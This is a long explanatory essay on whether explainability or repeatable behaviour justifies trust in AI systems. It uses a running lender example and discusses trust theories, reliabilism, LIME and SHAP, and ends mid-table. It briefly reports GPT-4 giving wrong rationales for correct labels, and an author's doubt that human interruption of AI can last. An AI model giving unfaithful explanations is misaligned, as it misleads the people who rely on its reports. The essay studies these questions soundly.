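# Explainability or Deterministic Behaviour as a Basis for Trust in AI Systems

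## What trust, explanation and determinism mean

Engineers, philosophers and regulators propose explainability and determinism as grounds for trusting an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A system is explainable to the extent that people can find out how it reaches its outputs. It is deterministic, in the strict sense, if the same input under the same settings always gives the same output. Many people use "deterministic" more loosely, for software that follows fixed rules or has mathematically proven behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires an explanation at all. Part of the wider dispute is about words, because people tend to group together the claims that a system is repeatable, predictable, correct and understandable, even though one can be true when another is false.

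### Trained models and language models

In ordinary software, a programmer decides what each line does. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, defines machine learning as the branch of AI in which algorithms let computers learn from data instead of following hard-coded rules. The programmer writes the general form of a calculation, and a training procedure fills in its numbers. The procedure runs the calculation on past cases, measures how far the results are from the known answers, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many times. The calculation with its final numbers is called a trained model. A neural network is a trained model built from many layers of simple arithmetic. It may hold thousands or billions of numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

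An imaginary lender uses a neural network to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. The network takes forty figures about the applicant (income, existing debts, missed payments and so on) and returns its estimate as a score between 0 and 1. The lender's policy is to decline anyone who scores above 0.2, though a loan officer can override the score. Many of the forty figures come from payslips, bank statements and employers' letters, and the lender uses a separate language model to extract them.

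A language model is also a trained model, but its output is text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ (sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Suppose the lender's model has to report whether an applicant's job is permanent, and the only possible tokens are "permanent", "temporary" and "unclear", with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so about one run in three gives something other than "permanent". At 0.5, the probability of "permanent"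 rises to about 87%. At zero, the program skips the draw and takes the most probable token, although small variations in the servers' arithmetic can still change the text. A single different token can change the rest of the text, because every later token depends on it.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when they would lose something if it failed. This is close to the 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, calls that definition the most widely used but treats trust as an attitude that comes before the willingness. In the review, trust is the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable.

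Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They adopt a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, with other influences along the way. A loan officer who is short of time may follow every score without trusting any of them, while a colleague who trusts the network may not use it because the software is too slow to open. How often officers follow the score therefore measures reliance and is weak evidence about trust.

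Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that justify depending on it, whether or not anyone does. Lee and See compare people's trust with what the automation can do. When trust exceeds capability, people misuse the automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When trust falls short, people leave useful automation idle, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. The aim is for trust to match capability, which Lee and See call calibration. They also want trust to be specific. If the network errs twice as often on self-employed applicants as on salaried ones, an officer who trusts it equally for both may have the right level of trust on average, but too much for the self-employed and too little for the salaried. Calibrated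 reliance means following a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong.

Lee and See divide the possible bases of trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation, and purpose is why the designers built it. In these terms, the dispute between explanation and dependable behaviour is mostly about process and performance. Lee and See would not choose between them, because they report that trust with several bases can be stable where trust with only one is fragile. The studies they cite for this are about trust between people, so applying the finding to machines is partly an inference.

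### Trust in a contract

A loan officer can trust the network to rank applicants by risk but not to treat two neighbourhoods alike. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) argues that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep some contract, meaning a stated or implied commitment about its behaviour, and that any discussion of trust has to specify the contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it can and accept the risk that it cannot. If they see no risk, there is no trust. In the paper's credit-scoring example, the loan officer risks a default, and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate than they deserve.

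Trust can exist without trustworthiness, so Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both polished interfaces and good models, but the interface does not improve the predictions. A user whose trust comes from the interface would keep trusting the model if someone secretly made it worse. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and nothing goes wrong.

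Under this definition, we can test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the model more or less capable, and measuring their trust again. The lender could have its officers work for a month with a deliberately weakened network. If their trust did not change, it did not depend on the network's ability. Jacovi and Miller concede that methods for checking whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped, and a lender would have good reason not to run this test on real applicants.

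In their account, warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user must understand the system's true reasoning process, and that process must match what the user already considers good reasoning. Even a small decision tree may not produce intrinsic trust, because a layperson who doesn't know how the task should be done gains nothing from being able to read the tree. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It is only as good as the evaluation behind it, so the test cases must resemble the cases the system will face later. For example, a lender that tests its network on loans from a boom learns little about how the network will perform in a recession.

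Jacovi and Miller use "reliance" for dependence on things that nobody thinks have intentions, such as a stool. Lee and See use the word differently, and reliance in their sense is easier to measure because an observer can record whether an officer followed the score.

### What counts as an explanation

Explanations of AI systems come in several forms. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for a person to read and compute by hand, so it serves as its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after the model has decided, for instance a chart showing which of an applicant's forty figures raised the score. A language model can also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. A plausible explanation need not be faithful,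 and a reader usually cannot tell whether it is from the text alone.

### Five properties of behaviour

A system is repeatable, or deterministic in the strict sense, if the same input under the same settings always gives the same output. Bitwise determinism, the most demanding form, also requires the numbers computed inside the system to agree in every bit. The lender's scoring network is repeatable if its software and hardware do the same arithmetic each time, so that an application that scores 0.31 today also scores 0.31 next week.

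A system is predictable if a person can say in advance how it will behave on an input it has not yet processed. Determinism does not make the network predictable, because no officer can work out how it will score forty new figures without running it.

A system is robust if small or irrelevant changes to its input do not change its output. A rule that declines anyone who earns less than £2,000 a month is perfectly predictable but not robust, because a difference of one penny can change the decision. Sometimes that is deliberate, since a threshold has to be set somewhere.

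A robust system can still be incorrect. The lender's language model might mistake gross pay for take-home pay on every payslip, whatever the layout or typeface. An output is correct if it matches the truth or, where there is a specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must not do), if it satisfies the specification.

An output is verifiable if evidence can show that it is correct, and some correct outputs are not. When the lender refuses an applicant who would have defaulted, it makes the right decision but will never find out, because there was no loan to default on. An output can also be verifiable without being repeatable. A language model that attaches a page reference to each figure may cite the payslip on one run and the employer's letter on the next, and an officer can check either.

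Definitions of trustworthiness differ on whether it must be verifiable. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines the word as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", where verifiability includes measurement and objective evidence. A system that is correct but can't be checked fails this definition but meets Jacovi and Miller's, which requires only the capability. The ISO/IEC definition suits anyone who has to justify a purchase or a licence to somebody else.

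Predictability can also mean a system's ability to signal when it is likely to fail, which is how Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the word in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. A system that is predictable in this sense succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. They tested 15 models as agents, which are language models that act through software tools, for example by issuing refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. Its consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and its overall consistency is the average across tasks. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures whether the outcome repeats, not whether it is correct. The results give some reason to separate the two, since smaller models were often at least as consistent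 as larger ones.

### Repeatability and explanation are independent

The lender could replace its network with three rules: decline anyone who missed three or more payments in the past year, decline anyone whose repayments would exceed 35% of income, and approve everyone else. It could also leave the decision to a language model that samples its tokens at random, and either ask the model for reasons or not.

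| | Comes with an explanation | Comes without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable** | A readable list of rules | A fixed neural network that scores applicants |
| **Not repeatable** | A sampled language model that writes out its reasons | A sampled language model that writes only its answer |

The neural network is repeatable but opaque. Anyone with access can print all its numbers and recompute a score, but still won't have a reason to give the applicant. The language model that writes out reasons may approve an application on Monday and decline it on Tuesday, giving fluent reasons both times, with no guarantee that either set reflects how it reached its decision. So neither repeatability nor explainability implies the other. A system's place in the table also doesn't show whether its decisions are correct, since even the three rules may be bad ones.

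### What engineers mean by "trustworthy"

Working engineers tend to describe trustworthiness in terms of behaviour. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about using generative AI in software. Three research teams, based in Sweden, Italy and the United States, recorded nearly 20 hours of semi-structured video interviews. The participants worked in telecommunications, defence, cars, aviation, banking, energy, government and business software. The researchers chose them for variety and experience, partly through their own networks and recommendations from earlier interviewees, so the answers show a range of views but not how common each one is among engineers. Loan applicants and other people affected by AI decisions might define trustworthiness differently.

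The interviewees largely agreed that a system deserves trust when it performs its intended task every time and does nothing beyond that task. An architect of defence surveillance systems described three of the properties above. He wanted to know what an action would lead to (predictability) and wanted a slight change of input to change the output only slightly (robustness), and he said people would abandon a system that responded quite differently to the same question asked twice (repeatability). He also wanted assurance that the system was not "talking to some secret server somewhere". A practitioner in insurance named security and repeatable or grounded results. An engineering lead at a retail bank, the interviewee closest to the imaginary lender, asked for a process that performs as planned and that people can audit and trace. Among these definitions, his comes nearest to requiring explanation,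 although Bosch and colleagues include traceability and comprehensibility among the eight dimensions of their resulting model.

The interviewees disagreed about how to establish trust. Bosch and colleagues distinguish four approaches: measuring outcomes in use, disciplined engineering with staged tests, accepting a bounded rate of error, and treating the model as untrusted while building safeguards around it. The defence architect gave up part of his definition when the interviewers pointed out that generative AI is probabilistic. He said the wording of an answer may vary, provided its facts are correct. A development lead in airline crew planning saw AI as less of a departure from earlier software. Airlines had for decades scheduled crews with optimisation software whose workings their staff could not see, and some 10,000 crew members would look at a schedule and wonder why they had not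 got a particular assignment. He would treat AI the same way as the older software and keep measuring the outcome.

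## Does trust require an explanation?

The airline development lead was willing to rely on software whose workings his staff could not see, as long as he could keep measuring its results. Many scientists and philosophers think measured results are not enough to justify trust. Others think they are enough, or that people should trust the company behind the software rather than the software itself.

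### What testing leaves out

The main argument for requiring explanations starts from the limits of testing:

1. Tests show how well a model performs on cases like the ones in the test.
2. In use, the model will also meet cases unlike those, and some of its most harmful failures may be among them.
3. To judge whether good performance will carry over to such cases, people have to know what produces it.
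4. So good test results alone do not justify trusting a model when the stakes are high.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, defend a version of this argument for science and engineering. They contrast "trust by performance" with "trust by understanding" as ways to certify that a model is safe to deploy. They argue that a certifier who looks only at performance has a poor idea of the conditions under which the results hold and of how the model fails, may miss biases, and will find it hard to say who is liable after an accident. Under trust by understanding, the certifier examines explanations as well as performance, so the proposal supplements testing.

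They draw on aircraft investigations, in which engineers work backwards from a failure through the steps that led to it. For AI, they would compare explanations with known physics, watch how the explanations change under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. An engineer would have more confidence in a model that predicts structural failure from strain readings than in one that predicts it from the sensor's brand, even if both scored the same on past data.

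Vinuesa and colleagues offer this as a proposal and do not report a trial in which certifiers with explanations caught more failures than those with only test results. They also warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and must themselves be tested. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) supports the third premise, arguing that even a good record across varied benchmarks leaves a gap because it does not show how the model produces its results internally. But a certifier can narrow that gap in other ways, such as testing the model on deliberately strange cases. Knowing what produces a model's success only helps if the certifier also has some idea of how new cases will differ.

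A model's predictions can be accurate but dangerous to act on. Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because doctors typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment. More testing on the same kind of records would not have revealed the problem, because the prediction was correct there.

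A doctor who learns that asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk of death can see at once that something is wrong. However, someone could also have found the fault without looking inside the network, by asking what the prediction was for. The network estimated the risk of death under existing care, while the hospital needed to know the risk without that care.

### Contesting a decision

Explanations also matter to the people affected by a decision. Someone disadvantaged by a decision should be able to challenge it, but they cannot challenge the reasons for it without knowing them. Whoever made the decision therefore has a duty to give them those reasons. Some laws recognise a right of this kind.

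Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a case from Datta, Sen and Zick, who developed a method for measuring how much each input influences a model's output. A model had classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as low-income although he had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 were classed that way. He might reasonably have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was to blame, but the method attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education. If that was accurate, it gave him something specific to dispute, namely whether an unmarried person's capital gains should count for less.

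People can challenge some decisions without an explanation of the model. If a lender's language model misreads a payslip, the applicant only needs to see the figure the lender used. An unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because the applicant will spend the appeal arguing against grounds that played no part in the decision.

High accuracy is a weaker reply to the argument from contestability than to the argument from testing, because a person contesting a decision may object to the reason for it. A model that never failed could still decide on unacceptable grounds, even though Vinuesa and colleagues and critics of explainable AI all accept that it would need no explanation for practical purposes. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network with a reported accuracy of about 95% at classifying people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photographs. They argue that a judge who sentenced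 someone because of the curve of their nose would violate due process, however accurate the network was.

### Who explains the explanation?

Post-hoc explanations lead to a regress. If the lender uses a second program to explain its network's scores, Durán and Pozzi point out that this program may itself be biased, leave out something important, or have been designed to favour the lender. Checking it with a third program raises the same doubt again. The lender can keep adding programs until one is simple enough for people to inspect, though the chain may then be too long to be useful, or it can accept one of the programs on faith. Even a faithful explanation does not show that the output is right. A network may classify a harmless mole as cancerous because it is asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm, and a program may report those reasons correctly.

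Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, turn the regress into a formal dilemma. Let M₁ be an opaque model and M₂ a simpler proxy that explains it, and let P be the set of incomplete or unfaithful proxies:

P = {M₂ : M₂ does not completely and faithfully match M₁}

If M₂ is in P, the relation between the two models is unclear, and explaining it requires an M₃, then an M₄, and so on. If M₂ is not in P, it explains M₁ completely, so M₁ is no longer opaque and the proxy is unnecessary. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would have to both contain and not contain itself.

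The comparison overstates the argument's strength, because neither branch ends in a contradiction. The first assumes that an incomplete explanation always needs another model to explain it, but a direct test is often enough. If a proxy attributes a refusal to missed payments, the lender can remove the missed payments from the application, run the network again and see whether the score falls. An explanation can also omit a great deal and still be right about what matters to the applicant. In the second branch, the proxy becomes superfluous only after it has provided the explanation.

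The regress is still a serious practical worry, because lenders have to run such tests and many will not. A model that people can read directly avoids the regress, which is one attraction of Cynthia Rudin's proposal to use only readable models for high-stakes decisions.

### Do people face the same demand?

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, partly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer can explain a refusal by citing considerations such as missed payments, but she cannot describe the processes in her own brain, and nobody asks her to. The reasons she gives may also be false. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting, when the real cause was which hand they favour. If ordinary reasons are good enough from the officer, demanding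 a full account of a neural network's arithmetic seems to be a double standard.

Peters replied in 2023 that giving reasons affects what people do next. An officer who says she refused an applicant over missed payments is under some pressure to refuse the next applicant with the same record, and her colleagues can hold her to it. Her explanation is therefore evidence about her future decisions, even if it misdescribed the last one. A post-hoc explanation of a network has no such effect, because it doesn't change the network's weights. A language model is a partial exception, since the reasons it writes can influence the rest of that answer, but they don't affect how it treats the next applicant in a fresh run.

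The strength of Peters's reply depends on how consistently people act on their stated reasons, which is an empirical question. A single network also repeats its mistake on every applicant, while fifty officers would probably make different mistakes. But the lender can rerun the network a thousand times with one figure changed, which wouldn't work with an officer, who would remember the application.

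The double-standard argument works as a reply to anyone who demands a complete account of a model's internal workings, but it is much weaker against an applicant who wants to know why they were refused, because we do expect the officer to give reasons.

### Trusting what works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Medicine therefore seems to offer a counterexample to the demand for explanations:

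1. Careful trials can justify trusting a treatment even if nobody knows how it works.
2. An accurate but opaque model is like such a treatment.
3. So careful testing can justify trusting an opaque model.

Defenders of this argument add that plausible explanations have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were developing more cancer, and dying more often, than the control group. Insisting on simple models can also do harm. If an opaque model detects more tumours than a readable one, a hospital that chooses the readable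 one will miss tumours it could have found.

The mastectomy case does not count against examining models, because the surgeons' false theory was about cancer, whereas an explanation of a neural network is a claim about the network. A doctor who finds out that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk score has learned something about the model, but has not proposed a theory of pneumonia. The historical failures are a reason to test theories of disease before acting on them.

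The second premise is also doubtful for most models, given how developers test them now. A randomised drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas an accuracy test measures how often a model's outputs match known answers. The pneumonia network could pass an accuracy test, and patients could still die if a hospital acted on its predictions. A closer equivalent of a drug trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the model and compare what happened to their patients. Even then, the result may not hold at another hospital, because a model's inputs vary with local scanners, record-keeping and admission rules, while a pill is chemically the same everywhere. The argument does justify trust in a model that has passed such a trial and works in similar conditions, whether or not anyone can explain it.

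### What reliabilism counts as evidence

Reliabilism is the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Most people are justified in believing what they see, although few of them could explain how vision works. Durán and Formanek applied this view to computer simulations in 2018 under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán and others have since extended it to medical AI. On this view, we can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm works internally, if we have evidence that it is reliable. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that produces scientifically valuable outputs more often than not.

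They count three sorts of evidence:

- Technical performance, which includes accuracy and error rates but also how developers collected the data, wrote the code and validated the system.
- Scientific practice, meaning how well the system and its data incorporate established theories, hypotheses and principles.
- Scrutiny by a wider community, through debate, replication and independent testing by bodies such as drug regulators.

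Durán and Pozzi's example of scrutiny is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib could increase herpes infections in certain patients. The team behind the system agreed and advised caution for those patients. Durán and Pozzi hold that the dispute left the recommendation better justified, without anyone needing to examine the algorithm's inner workings.

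Reliabilism requires much more evidence than a good test score. A large part of that evidence concerns what Lee and See call process, because it covers how people built and checked the system. The evidence leaves out only how the trained model computes a particular output. The approach also depends on developers sharing this evidence, and many treat their methods as trade secrets.

The phrase "more often than not" is a weak standard. If 95 out of 100 applicants repay their loans, a program that approves everybody is right 95% of the time, even though it does not assess risk at all. The definition needs a threshold that depends on the task and how serious the errors are. Durán and Pozzi raise another difficulty, which they call the tyranny of the few. Nobody has all the relevant evidence about a system, so the few available indicators can have too much influence on the verdict. Durán and Pozzi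 do not know how many indicators would be enough.

### Unusual cases and changed conditions

Durán and Pozzi also imagine a medical AI that usually agrees with oncologists but tells one patient with cancer that they are healthy. Under reliabilism, the system still counts as reliable. A reliabilist can rightly reply that one mistake does not make a human oncologist unreliable either. But an average success rate does not show whether the mistake was bad luck or part of a pattern that will affect the next similar patient.

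Reliability can be measured separately for different groups, but unusual cases belong to small groups, where even a perfect record is weak evidence. If the lender's network has made no errors on n independent applicants of some type, the results rule out (at 95% confidence) only error rates above about 3/n. After 10,000 applicants, that limit is 0.03%. After 30, it is about 10%, so a perfect record on 30 beekeepers is compatible with the network being wrong about one beekeeper in ten. An explanation might help. If it shows that the network relied on the applicant's existing debts, and debts matter to beekeepers in much the same way as to everyone else, the officer has some reason to expect the network's record on other applicants to hold for beekeepers. That reason is weak if the explanation is inaccurate or the officer knows little about beekeeping.

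A reliable system can also become unreliable when conditions change. Reliabilists would respond by continuing to monitor it, which works well when errors show up quickly. But a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and by then it has made thousands more loans. Knowing which inputs the network relies on could help the lender notice the problem sooner. For instance, if the network puts great weight on permanent employment, the lender could recheck its predictions when local firms start to replace permanent jobs with short contracts.

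Monitoring is in some tension with a popular account of trust. Ferrario and colleagues, whose work Durán and Pozzi survey, say that a doctor starts to trust a system when she relies on it without continuing to check it. This is close to how people use the word, and relying on the system in this way saves the doctor time. But if nobody else is monitoring the system, she won't find out when it no longer deserves her trust.

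### Predictable conduct

Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, an essay reprinted from The Conversation, bases trust on being able to anticipate what others will do and expecting them to behave as they should. People can anticipate each other because they share human experience and respond to what others think of them. The essay concludes that AI systems lack both qualities and so do not yet deserve trust. Its example is a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and endanger its passengers. A human driver could explain the choice afterwards, but nobody could read an explanation from the car's trillions of parameters.

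The example conflates explanation and prediction. A driver's explanation after a crash does not help anyone predict that crash. People can also predict things they cannot explain. Someone who has watched a robotaxi stop for a thousand pedestrians has good grounds to expect it to stop for the next one, at least in similar traffic. Conversely, understanding how a lottery machine works does not enable anyone to predict the numbers.

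People often need to predict only the limits of what a system will do. The loan officer cannot predict the network's score for a new applicant, but he may know that the lender's software never releases more than £50,000 without a human signature. If he fears a larger unapproved payment, he does not need an explanation of the score. Such a limit protects only against dangers that somebody anticipated.

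Predictability is not enough for trust, since an officer who refuses everyone from one neighbourhood is predictable. This is presumably why the essay adds ethical norms. The essay overstates the difference between people and machines when it claims that AI does not adjust to how others perceive it. Developers now train language models on human ratings of their answers, although Afroogh and colleagues note that human preference does not verify that an answer is true.

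The essay also cites a US Department of Defense requirement that a person either initiate an AI system's action or be able to interrupt it. Its author doubts that such control can last once AI systems work inside other AI systems and act faster than people can intervene.

### Trust in people and institutions

Some philosophers think that the whole discussion has the wrong object. Ryan argued in 2020 that people cannot trust AI at all. As Durán and Pozzi present it, the argument is roughly this:

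1. Trust is reliance plus something extra, such as goodwill in the trusted party or an obligation for which that party can answer.
2. An AI system has no goodwill and cannot answer for anything.
3. So people can rely on an AI system, but they cannot trust it.

The first premise draws on how we react to failure. We feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret, but merely disappointed when a car won't start. Ryan also considers an alternative account, in which trust is a calculation that the other party will behave as expected. An AI system could meet that condition, but Ryan objects that this account describes reliance rather than trust, and suggests replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

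Starke and colleagues resist the second premise by attributing a minimal kind of agency to AI. They compare AI to the Berlin key, which helps get residents to lock the door because they cannot remove the key from the lock without doing so. The analogy does not answer Ryan, because nobody blames the key if the door is left open.

Much of this disagreement is about what "trust" means. If trust requires only a willingness to depend on something, people can trust a machine, and the loan officer often does. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) reports research by Malle and Ullman showing that people use trust-related terms in two main ways, for performance trust (reliable, capable) and moral trust (sincere, ethical). People tend to care more about performance trust with machines, although the paper argues that moral characteristics also deserve attention when a machine selects targets in war. *The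 epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to four different worldviews and doubts that a technical fix will provide one.

The question of responsibility has practical consequences. Bryson warns that companies may try to escape liability by blaming the autonomy of their software. Sutrop holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Nickel takes a middle position, arguing that a doctor who lets a system answer certain clinical questions gives it some of her authority and expects it to work as it should, but that its developers have the duty to make it work.

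Durán and Pozzi argue against Sutrop that developers cannot always foresee what a trained system will do. That seems right, but an institution can be responsible for a failure it did not foresee. The lender can have a duty to test its network, watch for errors and compensate people it wrongly refuses, even if no engineer could have predicted a particular refusal.

Trust in an institution can also be unwarranted. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualifications, and her patients presumably assumed that somebody had checked. An applicant who trusts a lender similarly assumes that the lender has examined its network. The lender then needs its own evidence, whether from test results, explanations or an outside audit. Trusting the institution instead of the machine settles who must answer for a failure, but not what the institution should have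 found out beforehand.

### Checking outputs instead

Afroogh and colleagues propose having experts verify the outputs of opaque models instead of trying to explain the models to end users. They argue that explanations are meant to help users trust a model to the right degree, but most users can't follow a faithful explanation of a deep network, and explanations simple enough for them are incomplete or false. Qualified experts can test outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes without explaining the model. Users can then rely on the experts, as patients rely on a doctor without knowing pharmacology. Research into how models work would continue separately as science.

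They also attribute five false assumptions to explainable AI research: that explanations are always necessary or beneficial for trust, that AI reasons as people do, that knowledge comes mainly from computation, that AI can produce valid knowledge without continuing input from experts, and that explanations lead users to trust a system to the right degree. The last is an empirical claim, and they cite experiments against it. The other four describe their opponents less fairly. Vinuesa and colleagues, for example, want experts to test explanations against known physics and warn against describing networks in human terms.

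"Verify" can mean two things in this proposal. It can mean that an expert checks each output before anyone acts on it. This works when checking is much easier than producing the answer, as when a loan officer compares an extracted salary with the payslip. It does not work for a prediction of default, which nobody can check in advance. "Verify" can also mean that experts check a sample of past outputs and certify the whole system. This is much closer to computational reliabilism and has the same problems with unusual cases and changed conditions.

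One example that Afroogh and colleagues cite against relying on explanations also gives a reason to check them. In a study of news verification, 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect rationales for correct labels of how reliable the news was. An expert who checked only the labels would have passed all of those answers, and would have had no warning if the faulty reasoning led to a wrong label on the next article. Whether the written rationale reflected how the model chose its label is a separate question.

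AI agents may choose different tools in a different order on each run, so Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant logs and software that enforces rules while the agent works. A log partly explains an agent's behaviour, since an investigator can use it to reconstruct what the agent did, though not necessarily why. They also exempt models that people can read from the start, and accept that post-hoc methods help developers find bugs.

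## Feature scores and readable rules as explanations of predictive models

A predictive model takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a number or a category. The lender's network uses forty features. Most post-hoc explanations of such models give each feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are two popular ways to compute these scores. Some researchers would rather avoid the scores and use a model that people can read.

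### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case. To explain why the network gave an applicant a high score, the program does the following:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the application by changing some of the figures. For a text it deletes random words, and for a photograph it greys out patches.
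2. It runs the network on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs.
5. It presents the weights in that formula as the explanation.

In the fourth step, the program looks for the formula g that minimises

sum over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

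where f(z) is the network's output for copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original. The user decides how many features g may contain and how fast the weights shrink. LIME never looks inside the network, so it works on any model.

Such explanations can reveal faults that are not apparent from a test score. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME gave large weights to words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts that contained "Posting" were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the program was right only 57.3% of the time. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original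 test but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone who chose between the two versions by test accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Testing on the web pages would also have revealed the fault, but someone would first have had to think of collecting them.

Ribeiro and colleagues also checked whether LIME identifies the features that a model really uses. They applied it to readable models that used at most ten features per case, and it recovered more than 90% of those features. This is only weak evidence about large neural networks, because the test models were simple. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that when a model's output is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. LIME can at least measure how well its formula fits the altered copies and warn the reader when the fit is poor.

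### SHAP

SHAP takes its method from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the features are the team and the model's output is the winnings. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the average output when i also becomes known. The score is therefore the average effect of learning i, over every order in which someone could learn the features.

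Suppose a small model predicts the probability that the lender will refuse an application, using only income and debt. An applicant has a low income and high debt. The model's refusal probability is 0.10 with neither fact known, 0.30 with only the low income known, 0.20 with only the high debt known, and 0.70 with both. There are two orders:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
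| Income first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Debt first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.35** | **0.25** |

The shares add up to 0.60, the difference between this applicant's 0.70 and the average of 0.10. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy three conditions: the shares add up in this way, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

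These conditions make the division fair in a sense, but the result can still mislead. Income on its own adds 0.20 and debt on its own adds 0.10, so the other 0.30 of the 0.60 comes from their combination. SHAP splits that 0.30 equally between income and debt. An applicant who sees only the final scores of 0.35 and 0.25 cannot tell that the combination mattered.

Most models cannot run with a blank input, so the program fills in unknown figures from other applicants and averages the results. It often assumes that the features are independent, so it may pair one applicant's small salary with another's large mortgage. The score then depends partly on how the network treats unrealistic applicants. With forty features there are also about a trillion sets to consider, so the program estimates the scores from a sample. Kernel SHAP, a common version, does this by fitting a weighted sum as LIME does,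 but with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

### What would reverse the refusal

The applicant probably wants to know what to change, and the shares do not settle this. Suppose that, at every level of income, 20% of applicants have high debt, 20% have medium debt and 60% have low debt. Two models could give these refusal probabilities to applicants with low incomes:

| Debt | Model A | Model B |
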